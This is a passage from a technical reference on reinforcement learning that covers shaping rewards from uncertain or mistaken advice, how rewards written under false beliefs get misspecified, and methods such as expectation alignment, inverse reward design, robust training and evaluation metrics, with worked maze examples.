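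It then rescales the probabilities of all the actions so that they add up to 1. The table shows the results for an agent with four equally likely moves and a rating for one of the neighbouring cells. The last two columns give the average number of successful crossings in 10,000 episodes, over 30 experiments, when a person rated 10% or 5% of the cells:

| Stated uncertainty | Chance of moving to a cell rated 2 | Chance of moving to a cell rated −2 | Crossings, 10% of cells rated | Crossings, 5% of cells rated |
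|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 8% | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 38% | 14% | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 32% | 18% | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 22% | 1,126 | 1,109 |

An unadvised agent managed 698 crossings. The improvement was statistically significant for uncertainties up to 0.4 but not for 0.6 or 0.8.

The advisor in this experiment was one of the researchers and could see the whole map, and the researchers set the uncertainty artificially. The experiment therefore measured how much benefit is lost when an advisor with correct information claims to be unsure. It didn't test whether stating uncertainty protects an agent from false advice. The formulas suggest that false advice would do less damage if it were stated with doubt, because doubtful advice changes the initial policy less.

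Giving negative advice with complete certainty is risky. A rating of −2 with no uncertainty reduces the move's probability to zero, so it works like an action mask. An uncertainty of 0.2 leaves the agent an 8% chance of finding out that the advisor was wrong.

### Confidence from disagreement

A program can also estimate confidence without asking the provider. In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a person watches recordings of the agent playing an Atari game and marks states and actions as good or bad. A neural network with ten separate outputs learns to predict these judgements, with each output trained on a different random sample. The agent receives a shaping reward only if the outputs agree closely enough.

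In *Bowling*, the agent scored 187 on average over five runs, 21.4% more than a human expert. When the network had only one output, and so no measure of disagreement, the agent scored less than the expert. The best setting accepted about 97% of the network's predictions about actions and 85% of those about states. Stricter and looser thresholds both lowered the score.

The program measures disagreement about actions by the standard deviation of the action numbers. Suppose eight outputs choose action 1 and two choose action 2. The standard deviation is 0.42, which is below the threshold of 1, so the program accepts the prediction. If the two choose action 4 instead, the standard deviation is 1.26 and the program rejects the prediction, even though the split is still eight to two. Renumbering the actions could therefore change which guidance the agent receives. Counting how many outputs agree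 would avoid this.

Disagreement among the ten outputs mainly shows that the network has seen too few similar examples, not that the person is wrong. If someone consistently marks moves towards the walled-up door as good, all ten will learn to agree with that person. Xiao and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong feedback. They found that the agent could get stuck repeating rewarded behaviour early in training, so they added a penalty for staying in almost the same state. To solve the same problem, they also suggest converting the feedback into a potential function.

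### When the task reward is too rare

These methods differ most when the agent has never reached the goal, as in the crafting game without guidance. A method that judges guidance by the task reward then has nothing to compare, but checking a plan requires no task reward. The agent can try a door and find that it doesn't open, even if it doesn't know what is behind it.

But a plan can contain steps that are possible and still useless. The agent completes these steps, so their confidence values stay high and the program keeps them. A learned weight can correct this kind of error, provided that the agent has found the goal and can tell that the step costs it reward:

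| Method | A wall blocks the planned route, and the agent has never reached the goal | The agent can reach the goal, but a possible step in the guidance is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the plan | Deletes the door after a search | Keeps the step |
| Correcting the map | Lowers the door's probability, and that of any real route the agent hasn't used | Keeps the step while the agent uses it |
| Learned weights | No useful signal | Can reduce the step's reward |
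| PIES | Fades all the advice on schedule | Fades all the advice on schedule |
| Stated uncertainty | No correction to the advice | No correction to the advice |

Rare rewards are a particular problem for PIES because it phases out good advice along with bad. If the agent needs 500 episodes of guidance to find the goal and C is 100, the guidance ends far too early. A Bayesian combination could also go wrong if it weights experts by how well their potentials predict the agent's returns. An expert who correctly rates a difficult route highly will seem wrong until the agent completes that route, so a run of failures could shift weight to a more pessimistic expert.

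A designer could combine these corrections by checking for impossible steps from the start and learning weights once the agent has earned some task reward. The weights would still discourage a deliberate precaution, such as visiting D before taking the detour, because the precaution lowers the task return.

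## Handling rewards written under false beliefs

The corrections described so far depend on a correct task reward. If the provider wrote the task reward itself under a false belief, more training only makes the agent better at the wrong task.

In the door example, suppose the provider believes D starts a one-way passage to the goal, so that any agent entering D will reach it. The provider therefore gives a reward of 1 for entering D for the first time and no reward for the goal. In the true environment, an agent that has entered D has nothing left to earn, so one of the best policies is to enter D and then wait at the wall. Potential-based shaping cannot help, because it preserves the best policies of the task reward even when that reward is wrong.

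### How experts misdesign rewards

Experts make mistakes in reward design even in small tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward, meaning they trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the reward by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight self-driving research teams that described their process had worked the same way. Only one of the ten papers it examined fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

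Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for an agent in a simple gridworld. In the paper's test task, the agent has to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry. Food and water are in different corners, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. For 53% of the experts, the best policy under their reward differed significantly from what they intended. In addition, 68% had *overfitted* their reward, which means that it suited the algorithm or settings they had chosen but another reward would have done better across a wider range. (No whole number out of 30 gives 68%, so this figure probably covers fewer people.)

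The experts typically scored how good each situation was compared with the others, but an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time. In the maze, a provider might think being in D is a fifth as good as reaching the goal and give 0.2 for each step in D and 1 for the goal. If D were a one-way passage, the agent would earn 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 by going through it, and the reward would work. But in the true environment the agent can stay in D forever and earn 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while the detour earns 0.590, so waiting at the wall is the best policy even though the scores correctly rank the goal above D.

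Trial and error can expose a false belief if the designer watches the agent in the true environment. Someone who sees the agent standing at a wall will soon work out what is wrong. But with the reward for entering D, a graph of the reward earned would not expose the problem, because it would show a perfect score. A simulator that copies the provider's model would not expose it either, because it would contain the open passage.

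Overfitting also makes failures harder to interpret. When Booth and colleagues ranked reward functions by how well the trained agents did at the real task, changing the learning rate, discount factor or algorithm produced largely unrelated rankings. A reward that fails in one set-up may therefore still be sound, and changing the settings may break one that works.

### Starting from what the person expects

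Mechergui and Sreedharan treat a reward as a person's attempt to get a certain behaviour. Their framework, *expectation alignment*, keeps the person's model of the environment separate from the true one and defines four further terms:

- The *expectation set* is the full list of the person's limits on how often the agent visits certain states. A goal, for example, needs a frequency above 0.
- A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the person thinks the agent might choose under it would meet all the expectations in the person's model.
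- A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one of its best policies in the true environment breaks an expectation.
- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all the expectations in the true environment.

The reward for entering D is human-sufficient, because in the provider's model it always takes the agent to the goal. It is also misspecified, because waiting at the wall is one of the best policies under this reward in the true environment.

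A person could avoid the problem by listing every expectation, but Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that the list may be very long. It may also leave out states that the person wrongly thinks are impossible, such as a robot on top of a table.

They prove that for some pairs of models, no reward is both human-sufficient and correctly specified. Their proof uses the supervisor who confuses the safe and unsafe switches, so any reward that works in the supervisor's model has to favour the switch that is actually unsafe.

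The proof depends on what the supervisor can reward. In the paper's notation, a reward depends on a state and the action taken there. The agent cannot act in the two end states, so it can earn reward only by pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work in both models. Similarly, in the door case, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal leads the agent to take the passage in the provider's model and the detour in the true environment.

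Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that their theorem rules out methods that look for a single true reward, but it does so only for pairs of models like the one in the proof. In other cases, a shared reward exists and the provider chose a different one.

### Asking about individual states

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm tries to recover the person's expectations by asking them questions. It covers two kinds of expectations, states to avoid and states to visit, and assumes the program already has the person's model of the environment.

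1. The program works out the best policies for the written reward in the person's model. Any state that none of them visits might be forbidden. Any state that all of them visit might be a goal.
2. It then looks for a policy in the true environment that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If it finds one, it stops without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, it finds the policy that violates these conditions least, and asks about the states involved: "Do I need to avoid this state?" or "Do I need to visit it?"
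4. A yes turns the condition into a firm rule, and a no removes it. The program repeats the search until it finds a policy, proves that none exists or runs out of states to ask about.

Each search is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that existing software solves quickly. The printed version mistakenly requires the visits to a goal state plus a correction term to be at least 0, which is always true. The bound needs to be a small positive number instead, or a solution could skip the goal and still satisfy the constraint.

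In the maze, the best policies in the provider's model all visit S, D and the goal, and none visits any of the five detour cells. The program therefore begins with three possible goals and five possibly forbidden cells. No policy in the true environment visits all three goals and avoids all five cells. After at most six questions, the program learns that the goal is necessary and the detour cells are allowed, and it finds a policy that reaches the goal.

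This policy also steps into D first. Because this conflicts with no other condition, the program never checks whether it is necessary. The visit lowers the agent's return from 0.590 to 0.478, but it protects a provider who did want the agent to go there.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five types of gridworld, with four grid sizes and five random layouts of each size. The results for the largest grids were:

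| Task | What the person has wrong | Average number of questions | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a movable walkway | 14.3 | 139 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 11.8 | 135 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the agent can use | 4.4 | 225 |
| Puddle | Where each type of terrain is | 2.4 | 133 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 7.5 | 35 |

These grids have between 81 and 144 cells, so the program queried only a small share of the cells. An earlier query-based method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

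No people took part. The program looked up the correct answer to each question, and the researchers supplied the person's model. A real person might give an answer based on the same false belief as the reward. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a cell is slippery may say that the agent has to avoid it, and the program would make this a firm rule.

### Treating a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Its main assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If two goals would both explain the choice of reward in that environment, the agent should remain unsure which one the designer meant.

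Let w be a possible true reward, w̃ the reward that the designer wrote, and M̃ the environment the designer had in mind. Each reward is a list of weights on features, such as "visits D" or "reaches the goal". Let φ̃ record how often each feature occurs when an agent trained on w̃ acts in M̃. The probability that w is the true reward is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, and w·φ̃ is the value of the agent's behaviour if w is the true reward. β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, where φ records the behaviour that each one produces in M̃. The formula divides by Z(w) because a designer who could have reached the same aim in many ways was less likely to pick this particular reward.

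For the door, suppose that the provider wants either a visit to D or arrival at the goal, with equal probability, and that achieving the aim is worth 1. The provider could have written four rewards:

| Reward | Behaviour in the provider's model | Behaviour in the true environment |
|---|---|---|
| For entering D | Visits D and the goal | Visits D only |
| For reaching the goal | Visits D and the goal | Visits the goal only |
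| For completing the detour | Visits the goal only | Visits the goal only |
| For staying at S | Visits neither | Visits neither |

The provider writes the first reward. Let β = 2, so a reward that achieves the aim has weight e² = 7.39 and any other reward has weight 1. In the provider's model, two of the four rewards lead to D, so a provider who wants D would choose the first with probability 7.39 / (2 × 7.39 + 2) = 0.44. Three lead to the goal, so a provider who wants the goal would choose the first with probability 7.39 / (3 × 7.39 + 1) = 0.32. The agent should therefore assign a 58% probability that the provider wants D and a 42% probability that the provider wants the goal.

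If the agent wrongly uses the true environment as M̃, the first reward no longer leads to the goal. The two probabilities become 0.71 and 0.06, and the agent is 92% sure that the provider wants D. A larger β increases the contrast. With a perfect designer, the agent would assign the goal a probability of 40% in the first calculation and 0 in the second.

The method can therefore help when the designer had a false belief about the environment, but only if the agent has information about what the designer believed. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the agent also needs the set of rewards the designer could have chosen and a way to predict how an agent would behave under the one the designer wrote.

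An agent that is 42% sure about the goal has a good reason to visit D and then take the detour, since this achieves both aims. If it couldn't leave D, it would have to choose one aim, and the more probable one would be wrong. Asking the provider would be better, and 42% confidence is clearly low enough to justify it.

### Tests with unexpected lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a case where the designer's environment leaves something out. The designer writes a reward for a robot on a map with dirt, grass and a target. The robot then has to cross a map where 5% of the cells are lava. The reward gives no useful information about lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

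No lava appears in M̃, so every possible weight on lava explains the written reward equally well. The robot therefore has to plan with a wide range of possible weights. It samples weights from the posterior and chooses the route that does best when each step gets its lowest score across the sample.

This worst-case rule needs a reference point. If the program defines one action's features as all zeros, that action scores 0 under every reward. Even though that zero point is arbitrary, the robot would then choose the action unless the other one was better under every reward in the sample. In the tests, measuring features relative to their average on the training map worked best. But the test maps closely resembled the training map, and the researchers expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

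A robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings whose typical values differed by terrain. The task became much harder for all the methods when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

The drawback of caution is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They also note that their model of the designer assumes independent random errors, whereas a false belief can cause the same error repeatedly.

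Repeated errors are a particular problem when a program combines several rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and assumes that these choices are independent given the true reward. Suppose the provider writes the same kind of reward for three mazes, each with a walled-up passage that the provider believes is open. All three rewards come from one mistake, but the program treats them as independent evidence. If it uses the true mazes in its calculation, its confidence that the provider wants D rises from 92% to 99.9%.

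A program can also look for environments that would reveal a problem. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes test environments to the designer, who then revises the reward. The most useful environments often didn't look difficult. In one case, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Across six starting environments, the method did better than using the written reward and better than proposing random or difficult environments. The designer was a simulation that knew the true reward, so these tests don't show whether a person with a false belief would make the right revision.

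### Learning from people who misunderstand the environment

Programs can also infer a reward from a person's choices or corrections. Most of these methods assume that the person knows how the environment works and that any mistakes are random. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 participants, most of them undergraduates.

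The participants helped plan routes for an elf who had to cross a grid with holes to fetch a cookie. They were randomly assigned to read that the ground was either stable or slippery near the holes. They then rated the risk of slipping and gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to change course.

The instructions changed what people believed about slipping, and those beliefs predicted their feedback. This held for all three types of feedback and for pictures of both grass and ice. The trial assigned the instructions at random but not the beliefs, so the evidence that beliefs affected feedback is weaker. Participants never saw the elf walk a route. People who can watch the results may correct their beliefs, so the findings apply most directly to feedback on plans.

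In this task, a false belief can look like a preference. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 100. On slippery ground, the chance of slipping into a hole from a tile beside it is one in three, so crossing that tile has an expected penalty of about 33, equal to about 33 extra steps before discounting. If someone wrongly believes that the ground is slippery, a program that assumes they know it is stable may infer that they prefer longer routes.

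How much error these methods can tolerate depends on the kind of error. Suppose a program watches the supervisor with the two switches and assumes that people press the right one 90% of the time. If this supervisor understands the switches but presses the right one only 70% of the time, ten presses will typically include seven right and three wrong. The program then calculates odds of 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1 in favour of the correct goal, so it reaches the right conclusion but is overconfident.

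A supervisor who has the switches confused consistently presses the wrong one. After five presses, the odds are 9⁵ = 59,049 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal, and each further press multiplies them by nine. If the program instead starts with a 10% probability that the supervisor has the switches confused, its probability for the correct goal settles at 10%, however many presses follow, because a confused person who wants the safe state presses the same switch as a well-informed person who wants the unsafe one. Asking the supervisor what each switch does would show whether they are confused.

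Shaheen and colleagues cite Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and work by Viano and colleagues (2021) as evidence that such mismatches can lead to flawed rewards and worse performance. They also describe a method by Gong and Zhang (2020) that estimates a person's beliefs and reward together. Gong and Zhang found that ignoring false beliefs can lead a program to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

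### Training for the worst case

In *reward-robust training*, the designer specifies a set of rewards close to the written one, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. The method does not infer what the person meant. During training, a part of the program called the *adversary* searches the set for the reward under which the current policy does worst.

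Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that such a set usually contains many rewards that differ only by a potential-based term. These rewards rank all policies the same way, so the adversary wastes effort moving between them. Their method replaces each group of equivalent rewards with one representative.

They illustrate this with a choice between two actions that lead to the same state. The rewards r₁ and r₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible pairs form a square. Adding the same amount to both doesn't change which action is better, so only the difference r₁ − r₂ matters. Fixing r₂ at 0 reduces the square to a line on which r₁ runs from −1 to 1.

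Liu and colleagues prove that using representatives leaves the worst-case return of every policy unchanged. Their proof requires the starting state to have zero potential, which is not true in their own example. An agent that picks each action half the time has a worst-case return of 0 on the square, when both rewards are 0, but −0.5 on the line. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies under any one reward, but a worst-case comparison also depends on the level of each reward. In their experiments, they add a term to the training objective to keep the starting potential at zero.

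Searching the reduced set at every step would be slow. For two common kinds of set, worst-case training is equivalent to ordinary training with an extra term, such as a bonus for varied actions. The method therefore trains a neural network to find a potential, subtracts the resulting shaping term from the rewards, and runs PPO as usual.

Across eight tasks, including simulated robots and two Atari games, average returns were 9% to 38% higher with one kind of set and 12% to 108% higher with the other than in the same training without the subtraction. Each result comes from five training runs, and some confidence intervals overlap, including those for *Pong*. These tests measured performance on the original reward, so they mainly show that the agents learned better with the same amount of training.

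Another test more closely resembles training on a wrong reward. The researchers randomly changed the rewards during training so that moving backwards could also be rewarded, then scored the agents on the original reward. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the average return was −188 with the new method and −260 without it. Restoring the removed shaping term in stages lowered performance each time, which supports Liu and colleagues' explanation. But agents trained on the unchanged reward scored about 2,900 to 3,400 on the same task, so neither method came close to producing the behaviour the designer wanted.

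Robust training may not help at all with the walled-up door. The written reward gives 1 for entering D and 0 for the goal. Suppose the agent maximizes its worst-case return over every pair of values within a distance ρ of (1, 0). That return is 1 − ρ if it waits in D, about 1 − 1.11ρ if it visits D and then takes the detour, and −0.59ρ if it goes straight to the detour. Staying at S always gives 0. The agent therefore waits in D if ρ is below 1 and stays at S if ρ is above 1. It never heads for the goal, because the written reward does not indicate that the goal is valuable.

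### What each method assumes about the person

| Method | What the program needs to know | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation alignment | The person's model of the environment | Chose a reward that works in that model, and answers questions about states correctly |
| Inverse reward design | The environment the person had in mind, and the rewards they could have written | Makes random errors, with costly ones less likely |
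| Separate rewards for several environments | The same, for each environment | Makes independent errors in each environment |
| Standard learning from feedback | How the true environment works | Knows this too, and makes only random errors |
| Reward-robust training | How far the written reward may be from the right one | Wrote a reward within that distance |

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that, for a given true reward, the written reward is statistically independent of the environment. This would fit a provider who writes the same reward for every maze because they always expect doors to open, but not one who looks at each maze and writes a reward to suit it, as the designer does in inverse reward design.

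*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward matches a person's preferences between different patterns of behaviour. The paper warns that the score may mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect the person's true beliefs. Sincere preferences can also mislead designers if the person is wrong about where a behaviour leads. Showing people the outcome of each attempt as well as the plan should reduce this risk.

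Expectation alignment is the only method in the table that can show that the provider's wishes are impossible to meet. Suppose the provider really wants the agent to stay out of the detour cells, perhaps because the floor there is fragile. Once the provider has confirmed this and insisted on the goal, the linear program has no solution. The method then stops, and the provider has to decide whether to risk the floor, give up the goal or open the wall.

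## Measuring how much performance and intended behaviour survive

Researchers have to give a shaping method wrong guidance on purpose to find out how well it copes. Bahrpeyma argues that they cannot claim a method tolerates misleading advice unless they report such a test. Researchers also need to check more than the task reward, because an agent can earn all of it while ignoring how the guidance provider wanted the task done.

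### A test procedure

1. *Record the provider's assumptions.* List every belief about the layout, the dynamics and the agent's abilities that the guidance depends on. In the maze, these include "there is a door beside D" and "the door opens".
2. *Make one assumption false at a time, and by degrees.* In the maze with the walled-up door, the provider could believe that the door opens on 10%, 50% or 100% of attempts. Falsifying several beliefs at once would hide which one did the damage.
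3. *Train agents with correct, wrong and no guidance.* Use the same environment, algorithm and training budget for all of them, and change only the guidance. Walling up a real door would also make the task harder. The best return would fall from 0.9 to 0.590, and the wrong guidance would seem to have caused that loss.
4. *Score every agent on the task reward alone,* at regular intervals during training. Including the shaping reward would favour agents that follow the guidance, even into a wall.
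5. *Repeat the training with enough random seeds.* A seed is a number that determines the program's random choices, so each seed gives a separate run.

Tuning a method for the wrong guidance, as in the PIES experiments, makes this test too easy. Researchers should tune each method with correct guidance and keep those settings when they test it with wrong guidance. Bahrpeyma also recommends putting similar effort into tuning every method. Researchers should compare a method that revises its guidance during training with the best fixed potential and with a version of the same method that makes no revisions.

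Bahrpeyma found no benchmark that combines naturally sparse rewards, guidance of adjustable quality, targets that change during training and long sequences of subtasks, so researchers have to build much of the test themselves.

### Making advice worse by degrees

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, varied the quality of advice in Mountain Car. Each step has a task reward of −1. A simulated adviser adds 1 if the car accelerates in the direction it is already moving and subtracts 1 otherwise. They created 36 advisers, with accuracy and availability each ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and ran 100 experiments with each.

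Performance fell quickly as the advice became less accurate, with the largest drop when accuracy reached 40%. The agents could not recover while the wrong advice continued.

A likely reason is that the advice changed the best policy, which a potential-based reward would not do. If the adviser is always available and right with probability p, a correct move earns an average of 2p − 1 in advice. At 40% accuracy this is −0.2, so correct moves earn −1.2 per step in total and wrong moves earn −0.8. With the study's γ of 0.9, an agent that makes wrong moves forever has a return of −8, while one that drives correctly for 100 steps or more has a return of about −12.

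Real advisers may be close to this level. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses figures from a human trial in Mountain Car, where people judging the agent's actions were right 48.5% of the time and gave advice 26.9% of the time. Testing with only highly accurate advisers would show little about how an agent learns from people like these.

Bignold and colleagues' simulated advisers make random errors, whereas a provider who believes the walled-up door is still open makes the same error every time. To imitate that provider, researchers should give the simulated adviser a false belief and derive all its guidance from that belief. Bignold and colleagues suggest other ways to make advisers more realistic, such as limiting what they know about the environment or delaying their advice.

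### Four measures of performance

*Final return* measures performance at the end of training, so it depends on when training stops. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that if the learning curve is still rising at that point, final return probably measures early learning rather than the level the agent would eventually reach.

*Area under the learning curve* combines speed and performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula

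area = Σ ½(mₖ + mₖ₊₁)(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ),

where mₖ is the agent's score after tₖ training steps. Suppose one agent has success rates of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 after 0, 50,000 and 100,000 steps, and another has 0, 0.8 and 0.8. Both finish at 0.8, but their areas, divided by the length of training, are 0.40 and 0.60.

*Time to a threshold* is the first time the score exceeds a chosen level. With a threshold of 0.5, these agents take 100,000 and 50,000 steps. If a run never exceeds the threshold, its time is infinite, so researchers should report the median and the number of such runs instead of the mean. The final score of the unguided agents is a natural threshold for measuring recovery from wrong guidance.

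*Solve rate* is the share of runs in which the agent learns the task. It needs an interval to show how much it might change with different seeds. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but for 29 successes in 30 runs this gives 0.90 to 1.03, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a solve rate p over n runs, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

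with z = 1.96. In Syed's key-and-door experiment, the interval is 0.83 to 0.99 for shaping, 0.70 to 0.95 for masking and 0.52 to 0.83 for no guidance.

Time limits can distort all these measures. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm in Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode. Shorter limits made performance look better and more consistent, because the program returned stuck agents to the start sooner. For the same reason, a shorter limit would make an agent waiting at the walled-up door appear to perform better.

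Patterson and colleagues also give each agent a fixed number of steps instead of a fixed number of episodes. One agent might spend 9,999 steps in its first episode while another spends 100, so training both for the same number of episodes could give the slower agent much more practice.

### How many runs a test needs

Wrong guidance may trap only a few agents, and a small test can miss them. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of DQN runs perform very badly in PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task. A test of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately, but a test of that size still has a 21% chance of including no failures. It takes 59 runs to reduce that chance below 5%.

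Some researchers report the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes the average more stable, but it could remove every agent stuck at the wall. An average of all the runs can also be misleading. When Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents in Mountain Car, the average final return was about −425, but most agents finished near −450 and a smaller group near −250. A plot of the individual runs would show both groups.

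*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains that the number of runs needed also depends on the size of the effect. In Syed's experiment, the areas for shaping with correct and shuffled knowledge graphs differed by 0.75 standard deviations. A test needs about 29 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With ten runs per method, the chance is a little over one in three.

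*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, found that reliably comparing many algorithms in many environments could require more than 100 seeds for each combination.

### The share of the benefit retained

One ratio can summarise how much of the benefit of guidance remains when the guidance is wrong:

retained benefit = (wrong − none) / (correct − none).

Each term is a score, such as the area under the learning curve, for agents with that kind of guidance. A result of 1 means that wrong guidance helped as much as correct guidance, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative result means it did harm.

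The areas from Syed's shuffled-graph test give

- shaping: (0.45 − 0.39) / (0.65 − 0.39) = 0.23
- masking: (0.34 − 0.39) / (0.69 − 0.39) = −0.17.

Shaping therefore kept about a quarter of its benefit, while masking lost all of its benefit and did slightly worse than no guidance. Syed does not report this ratio, which is this reference's own arithmetic, as are the values below. They come from Syed's other experiment, which varied the number of important facts in the graph and whether they were true:

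| Important facts in the graph | Benefit retained by shaping | Benefit retained by masking |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −1.08 |
| One, correct | 0.52 | −0.33 |
| Two, correct | 0.48 | −0.14 |
| Three, false | 0.11 | −1.08 |

A provider can also use the ratio to work out how confident to be before using a method. If r is the retained benefit, guidance improves the average score when the probability that it is correct is above −r / (1 − r). For a mask with r = −1.08, the provider needs to be more than about 52% sure. With r = −0.17, about 14% is enough. This calculation covers only average performance, so a provider who needs to avoid total failure should require more confidence.

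The ratio can be very imprecise. Syed's results imply a standard deviation of about 0.27 between shaping runs. If the unguided runs vary by a similar amount, the retained benefit of shaping with a shuffled graph could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.75, even before allowing for error in the denominator. The ratio also becomes meaningless if correct guidance barely helps, because the denominator is then close to zero. For Syed's extra inputs, it is only 0.43 − 0.39 = 0.04.

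A *bootstrap* can estimate the uncertainty in the ratio. It draws a new sample of runs from each of the three groups, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the ratio. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form a 95% confidence interval.

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an older measure, the *transfer ratio*, which divides final performance with transferred knowledge by final performance without it. Dividing Syed's areas the same way gives 0.34 / 0.39 = 0.87 for masking with a shuffled graph. This ratio measures the loss compared with no guidance, but not how much correct guidance would have helped.

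### Why a high return can hide rejected advice

Policy invariance protects the task reward by letting the agent abandon advice that conflicts with that reward. Suppose the provider wants the agent to visit D before taking the detour. The visit lowers the task return by 0.112. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(S) from the return with or without the visit, so skipping D remains better by 0.112 however high the provider sets Φ(D).

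Advice about *how* to do a task therefore survives full training only if following it does not reduce the task reward. Even then, the agent may choose another policy that earns the same reward. An agent may visit D early in training because of the shaping reward and stop later as its value estimates improve, which would look like progress on a graph of the task reward.

*Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati, 2022) demonstrates the problem using Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot that earns task reward for walking. The paper adapts Hu and colleagues' method of learning weights for advice. The good advice matched the task reward exactly, while the bad advice came from a person who preferred the robot to stand.

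With the bad advice, the robot's return still came close to the best possible, but its learned reward ranked bent postures above straight ones. The high return was therefore not evidence that the robot had learned to prefer standing upright.

### Comparing preference trees

Verma and colleagues showed this difference with *preference trees*. A program gives the person pairs of images of the robot, and the person picks the better one in each pair. The program then pairs the winners, as in a knockout tournament, until one image remains. Finally, it condenses the results into a tree in which each image appears once.

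The program builds the agent's tree from the same starting pairs, but picks the winners using the agent's training reward, which combines the task reward with the weighted advice. The two trees matched when the advice was good, where the learned weight was nearly constant, but differed when it was bad.

Verma and colleagues showed the two different trees to 20 people, who all recognised that the preferences differed. The researchers then told them that one tree favoured a straight posture and asked whether the other favoured a bent one. Seventeen people agreed (85%, Wilson interval 64% to 95%). The question was leading, and nobody saw a matching pair of trees, so the test does not show how often people would see a difference where none existed.

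The trees also compare rewards rather than behaviour. This seriously limits their use for potential-based shaping, because a fixed potential keeps the provider's ranking of states throughout training. A tree built from that potential would match the provider's tree even if the trained agent ignored the advice, so a fidelity test must also measure the agent's behaviour.

### Counting the rules an agent follows

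Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, measured fidelity as the share of rules that the learned policy satisfied. The language model GPT-5 wrote the rules, which it predicted would lead to good play in two simplified Atari games. In *Kangaroo*, the player climbs ladders to reach a baby kangaroo, and in *Seaquest*, a submarine collects divers and must surface for oxygen.

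Some agents received a fixed rule before training, a shaping reward or both. Others could ask an expert about the states where they were least certain which action to take, up to three times in *Kangaroo* and five in *Seaquest*. The expert recommended an action and, for some agents, also identified the relevant facts, such as low oxygen. The agents satisfied the following shares of the rules:

| Guidance | *Kangaroo*, no threats | *Kangaroo*, with a monkey | *Seaquest* |
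|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 21% |
| Shaping reward | 100% | 25% | Not tested |
| Fixed rule | 100% | 25% | Not tested |
| Shaping reward and fixed rule | 67% | 25% | Not tested |
| Expert recommends an action | Not tested | 75% | 44% |
| Expert also identifies the relevant facts | Not tested | 100% | 75% |

The first *Kangaroo* test had three rules and the second had four, so the drop from 100% to 67% amounts to a single rule. The unguided agent also satisfied all three rules in the first test, so a perfect score does not prove that an agent followed advice. A fidelity test therefore needs an unguided agent for comparison, just as a performance test does. GPT-5 wrote the rules to describe good play, so the scores may differ from how well the agents did what their adviser wanted.

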